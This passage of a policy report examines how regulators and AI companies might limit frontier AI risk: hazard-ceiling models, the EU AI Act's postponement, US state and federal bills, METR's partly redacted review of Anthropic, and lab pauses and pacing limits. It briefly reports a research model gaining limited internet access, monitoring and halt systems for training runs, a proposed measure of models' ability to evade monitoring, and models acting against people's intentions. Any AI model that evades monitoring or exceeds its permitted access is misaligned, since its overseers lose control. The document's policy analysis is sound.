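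### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

People who propose slowing the most advanced AI laboratories, including some of the companies themselves, often promise both to limit the danger and to avoid falling too far behind a rival. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can keep both promises, and finds that this depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides.

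In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which people could permanently lose control of AI, rises as models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge grows. The model's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In that scenario, a laboratory going at full speed would take 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

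Without any safety knowledge, the final model in this scenario would have a hazard of at least 2.82 a month. A month at that rate would carry a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, which gives 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

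That is a minimum, since the laboratory also has to develop the model. Gan's practical plan is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the same development work takes 12.5 per cent of the laboratory's computing power instead of 50 per cent, and the rest can go to safety. The laboratory keeps both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service.

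Delay reduces danger only if somebody uses it for safety research. A month's pause used this way removes a fraction of all the danger still to come, but the laboratory's existing model stays dangerous for another month. In the scenario, total hazard over the whole period is 1.386 at full speed, and a month's pause at the start reduces it by 0.117. After month 15.9, a pause with safety research at its usual rate adds more danger than it removes. If safety research achieved nothing, every pause would increase the danger.

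The best date for a pause also depends on whether early safety knowledge remains useful for stronger models. If it does, a 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for model development moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If instead stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learn at the start is out of date by the end, the best pause starts in month 9. It leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start. The later pause would still break the monthly ceiling if the hazard were already above it when the pause began.

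Others put the danger much lower, and median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reran the scenario with lower figures, and the required productivity stayed the same only because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling had stayed fixed, the lower danger would have made both promises easier to keep.

A laboratory can also free up computing power for safety research without slowing down, by giving customers less. Gan (2026) estimated in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in the same scenario. Customers would lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise have received in the 18 months. If the chance at full speed were 25 per cent, it would fall to 14 per cent.

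### What a regulator could observe

| Assumption | What follows from it | Can a regulator observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time reveals harm without use | Adopt gradually | Partly, from the record of earlier tests |
| Only use reveals harm | Adopt sooner if adoption is reversible | Partly, from the same record |
| Adoption is hard to reverse | Take a smaller first step, unless the chance of harm is low | Partly, from the cost of switching back |
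| Damage grows with capability | Adopt a fast-growing technology more slowly | Only for harms that have already occurred |
| The firm knows more than the regulator | Set a fee and a limit, or a speed limit | No, but the limits do not require it |
| Safety research is productive enough | Promise both a ceiling and a deadline | Not yet |

A regulator could check the first two assumptions by listing the harms that appeared after earlier AI systems went on sale and counting how many tests had found before release. If tests found most of them, holding back the next system for testing would produce information, but if they found few, a longer test period would mostly delay the evidence that comes from use. The answer may differ between kinds of harm, because a laboratory can measure whether a model helps a user write harmful software, but not what happens to teenagers after several years with an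 AI companion.

The speed of learning by waiting is much harder to observe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ten years without a disaster reduce the chance of disaster from 20 to 13 per cent. If λ were 1 per cent instead of 5, the same ten years would reduce it only to 18 per cent. A regulator can't tell which λ is right from those years alone, because a decade without a disaster is likely under both values.

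Computing power is easier to measure than danger, so officials could enforce a limit on it without knowing what a laboratory has learned. They would still need their own estimate of the harm to set the limit. Gan points out that a regulator can tell whether chips are training models or serving customers more easily than it can tell safety research from capability research. A hazard ceiling is harder to enforce than either, because outside assessors would have to estimate the hazard, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it.

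Planners can partly choose how reversible AI adoption is. In Gans's example with a 30 per cent chance of harm, full adoption is worth 0.73 if the planner can reverse it, whereas the best irreversible plan is worth 0.28. The planner should therefore be willing to spend up to 0.45 to keep adoption reversible, for instance by paying schools and hospitals to maintain methods that work without AI.

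## Early AI laws, postponed duties and the argument over evidence (2023–2026)

Several legislatures had to decide what to do about AI before economists published their models of how fast to adopt it. The European Union wrote a broad law and then postponed its heaviest duties. American states passed narrower laws, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI.

### A law that chatbots overtook

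The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and impose heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and arrange human oversight.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme. The same model could write a poem or rank job applicants, and OpenAI did not decide which. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the makers of such general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, but that December the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Every maker must document its model and summarise its training data. Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must also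 assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

The slow legislative process helped here. If the EU had adopted the proposal in 2022, it would have had to amend the law almost at once. Instead, the Act came into force on 1 August 2024 with the new duties included, and they began to apply a year later.

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. National Law Review warns companies not to treat this as a general pause, since most of the Act kept its timetable.

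| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

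FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, explains that the delay was meant to allow time for technical standards, guidelines and national authorities. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the documents explaining how firms should comply. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk appeared at about the same time as the final amendment, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The EU was therefore waiting mainly for its own preparations, as firms had waited for guidance on the GDPR, and had not learned that hiring software was safer or more dangerous than it had thought in 2021.

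In November 2025 the Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The adopted version has fixed dates. Tying the start to the standards would have kept the duties from again coming due before the standards were ready, but company employees sit on many standards committees and would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive but risk another late amendment.

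The net cost or benefit of the postponement depends on facts that nobody has measured well. Suppose a provider must spend 100 to make a system comply, and there is an even chance that the final standards will force it to redo work that cost 40. A delay of 16 months saves 20 in expected rework and, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, about 6 more because the provider pays later. The delay is worthwhile if compliance would have prevented harm of 15 a year, or 20 over the 16 months, but not if it would have prevented harm of 30 a year, or 40 over the same period.

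Providers that had already complied by July 2026 saved nothing from the postponement, and may reasonably conclude that they would do better to comply late next time. The postponement probably does less harm than it seems to, because a duty prevents little where no national authority is ready to enforce it, and job applicants could still rely on discrimination and data protection law.

The same amendment also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people. The Commission's November proposal had contained no such ban, but around the start of 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated these images on a large scale. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the ban starts on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. Officials learned by doing in this case. The harm was visible to everybody, the remedy was simple, and hardly any legitimate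 business depended on the product. Hiring software has none of these advantages. A rejected applicant seldom knows that a program made the decision, so the software may be used for years without causing a scandal or producing much evidence.

### What American legislators tried

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of researchers for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, outside testing and incident reporting.

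In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The state cannot block a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the full duties cover. The GDPR's maximum is 4 per cent. The leading laboratories had already published safety policies, so SB 53 mostly made an existing practice compulsory. The veto deferred a rule that could have held back the technology, and California instead adopted one that collects information.

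Colorado followed the European approach. Its 2024 act requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked for changes. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on changes and postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

Rules for a few very large developers have so far taken effect on time in Europe and California, while rules for high-risk uses have been postponed in Europe and Colorado. One reason is that a rule on hiring software affects thousands of employers and suppliers, many without a legal department, while a rule on the largest models affects perhaps a dozen companies that already employ safety staff.

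In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that firms could not comply with fifty different laws. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The ten-year ban would have destroyed much of the value of waiting for evidence, although its supporters often described it as a way to do that. A state that defers a rule can still act if it later learns that a product is dangerous. Under the ban, it would have had to rely on Congress to act. The argument against conflicting state laws may still be sound, but it supports a federal law more than no law at all.

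Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to drug regulation by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

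### Waiting with the old laws in force

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the most direct option-value argument against new AI laws. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) objects to the common complaint that government is falling behind the technology. He argues that adopting a rule now gives up the option value of waiting, so when a technology is changing quickly, a wider gap between it and the law may be a reason to wait longer.

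Rinehart also argues that waiting does not leave the public unprotected. He counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other federal documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection law, the power to recall products and a long line of discrimination cases. A hiring program that rejects women breaks the law whether or not any statute mentions AI. His argument is strong when the harms are familiar and the victims identifiable, because a new statute then adds compliance costs and may add little protection.

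This argument is weaker for harms with no earlier equivalent. Courts can award damages after a model has helped somebody attack a water system, but they cannot order a developer to test for that ability beforehand. Rinehart replies that the federal government, not state legislatures, should handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". He also concedes that the regulator's option to wait creates uncertainty for firms, which is why large companies often ask for federal rules.

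Rinehart's argument assumes that the regulator will still be able to act later, which Callander doubts, and that waiting will bring new information, which other critics doubt.

### Evidence that nobody has to publish

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy should follow evidence but object to requiring strong evidence of harm before making any rule. Companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems and decide what to study. Tobacco companies, for example, called for more research for decades while keeping their own findings private. Harms that are easy to measure therefore get attention first, and a government that demands proof before acting may never receive it. The paper recommends procedural rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents, giving outsiders access and protecting whistleblowers, which a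 government can justify without proof that AI is dangerous.

The earlier example of a rule that costs 40 shows when such a procedural rule is worthwhile. Acting at once was worth 10. Waiting a year was worth 20 if the year was certain to reveal a harmful product, but only 10 if it revealed the harm half the time. If firms keep their findings private and the chance of discovering the harm is only 30 per cent, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 40 = 6, and the regulator should adopt the rule immediately. If a reporting requirement costs 2 and raises the chance to 80 per cent, requiring the reports and then waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 − 2 = 14, which is more than acting at once or waiting without the reports.

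People who want to wait should therefore often support reporting requirements, because these make waiting valuable. Rinehart's emphasis on detection supports the same conclusion. People still disagree about whether detection will happen without a law. Companies publish a good deal voluntarily, and a reporting rule can fail if firms respond with long documents that reveal nothing. It can also discourage firms from looking for dangers if what they report leads to a fine, as in the model by Figueroa and colleagues.

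A report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what voluntary access can achieve and its limits. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, starting in August 2026, with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment.

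METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The underlying measurement used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

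Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their AI research. That is a serious reason, but it leaves the company deciding what the public may know about the risk the company creates.

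Public and private information already differed in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report from that month. The public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

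The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

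METR's position also shows the limits of relying on companies to invite outside reviewers. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research. One member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

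A government regulator could read what Anthropic removed without passing it to rivals, as the FDA does with drug companies' trade secrets. The work took about half a year of one person's time, so the obstacle was access, not expense. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who expects rapid and dangerous progress, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would produce one set of documents on one date. Evaluators working permanently inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would see changes as they happened, but the government would have to recruit people who can understand those changes and pay them enough to stay.

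### Building defences instead

Another response is to prepare for harm without first settling how dangerous the technology is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology improves. AI may design a drug quickly, for example, but the drug will still need years of clinical trials. They want governments to reform such institutions and to centre their defences on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

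They see some value in slowing down, because it leaves time to influence how people use the technology. But they object to preserving current arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also took time to spread.

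Their disagreement with those who expect an imminent takeoff in AI research is partly about measurement. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, and METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training entirely on its own. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in November 2026 fits both views, since other people can check a proof. The two sides disagree about whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of research, and both are still collecting evidence.

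Resilience has an advantage over the usual choice between acting and waiting, because it does not require a probability for each danger. A hospital that can run without its AI system is safer whether the danger comes from a cyberattack, a faulty update or a model that behaves in unintended ways. Money spent on resilience is partly a sunk cost, but it also makes adoption easier to reverse, which is valuable in the formal models.

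Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks. Operators save money by adopting AI and bear only part of the cost of a failure, so they have too little reason to keep a backup. Resilience may therefore need rules too, such as a requirement that power companies test manual operation every year. Resilience works best against harms that are local or that develop slowly enough for people to repair.

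### Pausing and pacing

AI companies have also slowed themselves down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Under the safeguards that followed, monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they would have to stop the run, which could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection.

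A month later a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then cut off live internet access during such training and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause was short and easy to reverse, and it was useful because engineers used the time to repair a known weakness. OpenAI chose when the pause began, how long it lasted and what counted as a repair, whereas the scientists who paused gene splicing in 1974 asked everyone in their field to stop.

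"Pacing" is a broader idea, in which companies keep developing AI but limit its speed or size. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the leading companies signed a joint letter on pacing and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. The proposal resembles the adaptive cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, except that the companies would set the limits.

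On the same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This wait is a modest measure. If a laboratory produced a new model every 120 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take 134 days and progress would slow by about 10 per cent. Research that had doubled in speed would still be about 1.8 times as fast as it was before the doubling.

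A limit also requires a way to measure models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. If the model gives the word that comes next a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors, and proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

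Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power, the measure that both the EU and California use. Laboratories keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models over time. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred perplexity for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

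Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, praised the measure as a research tool and gave three objections to using it as a limit. His main objection is that the measure misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index.

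| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objects that a laboratory could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

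The figures make the first objection hard to dispute. The others are arguments about how companies would behave, but they match what happened when governments limited one thing and not its substitute. Kaplan would keep perplexity and add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to cheat than one. But most of the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, which METR tried to estimate at Anthropic, is still secret.

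Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would adopt the limits individually, so nobody could punish a laboratory that broke them. In the gene-splicing case, the National Institutes of Health could withdraw a laboratory's funding, but private investors pay for AI. Congress could create a penalty. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. In those 18 months, at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would improve on well-specified tasks as much as they used to in three years.
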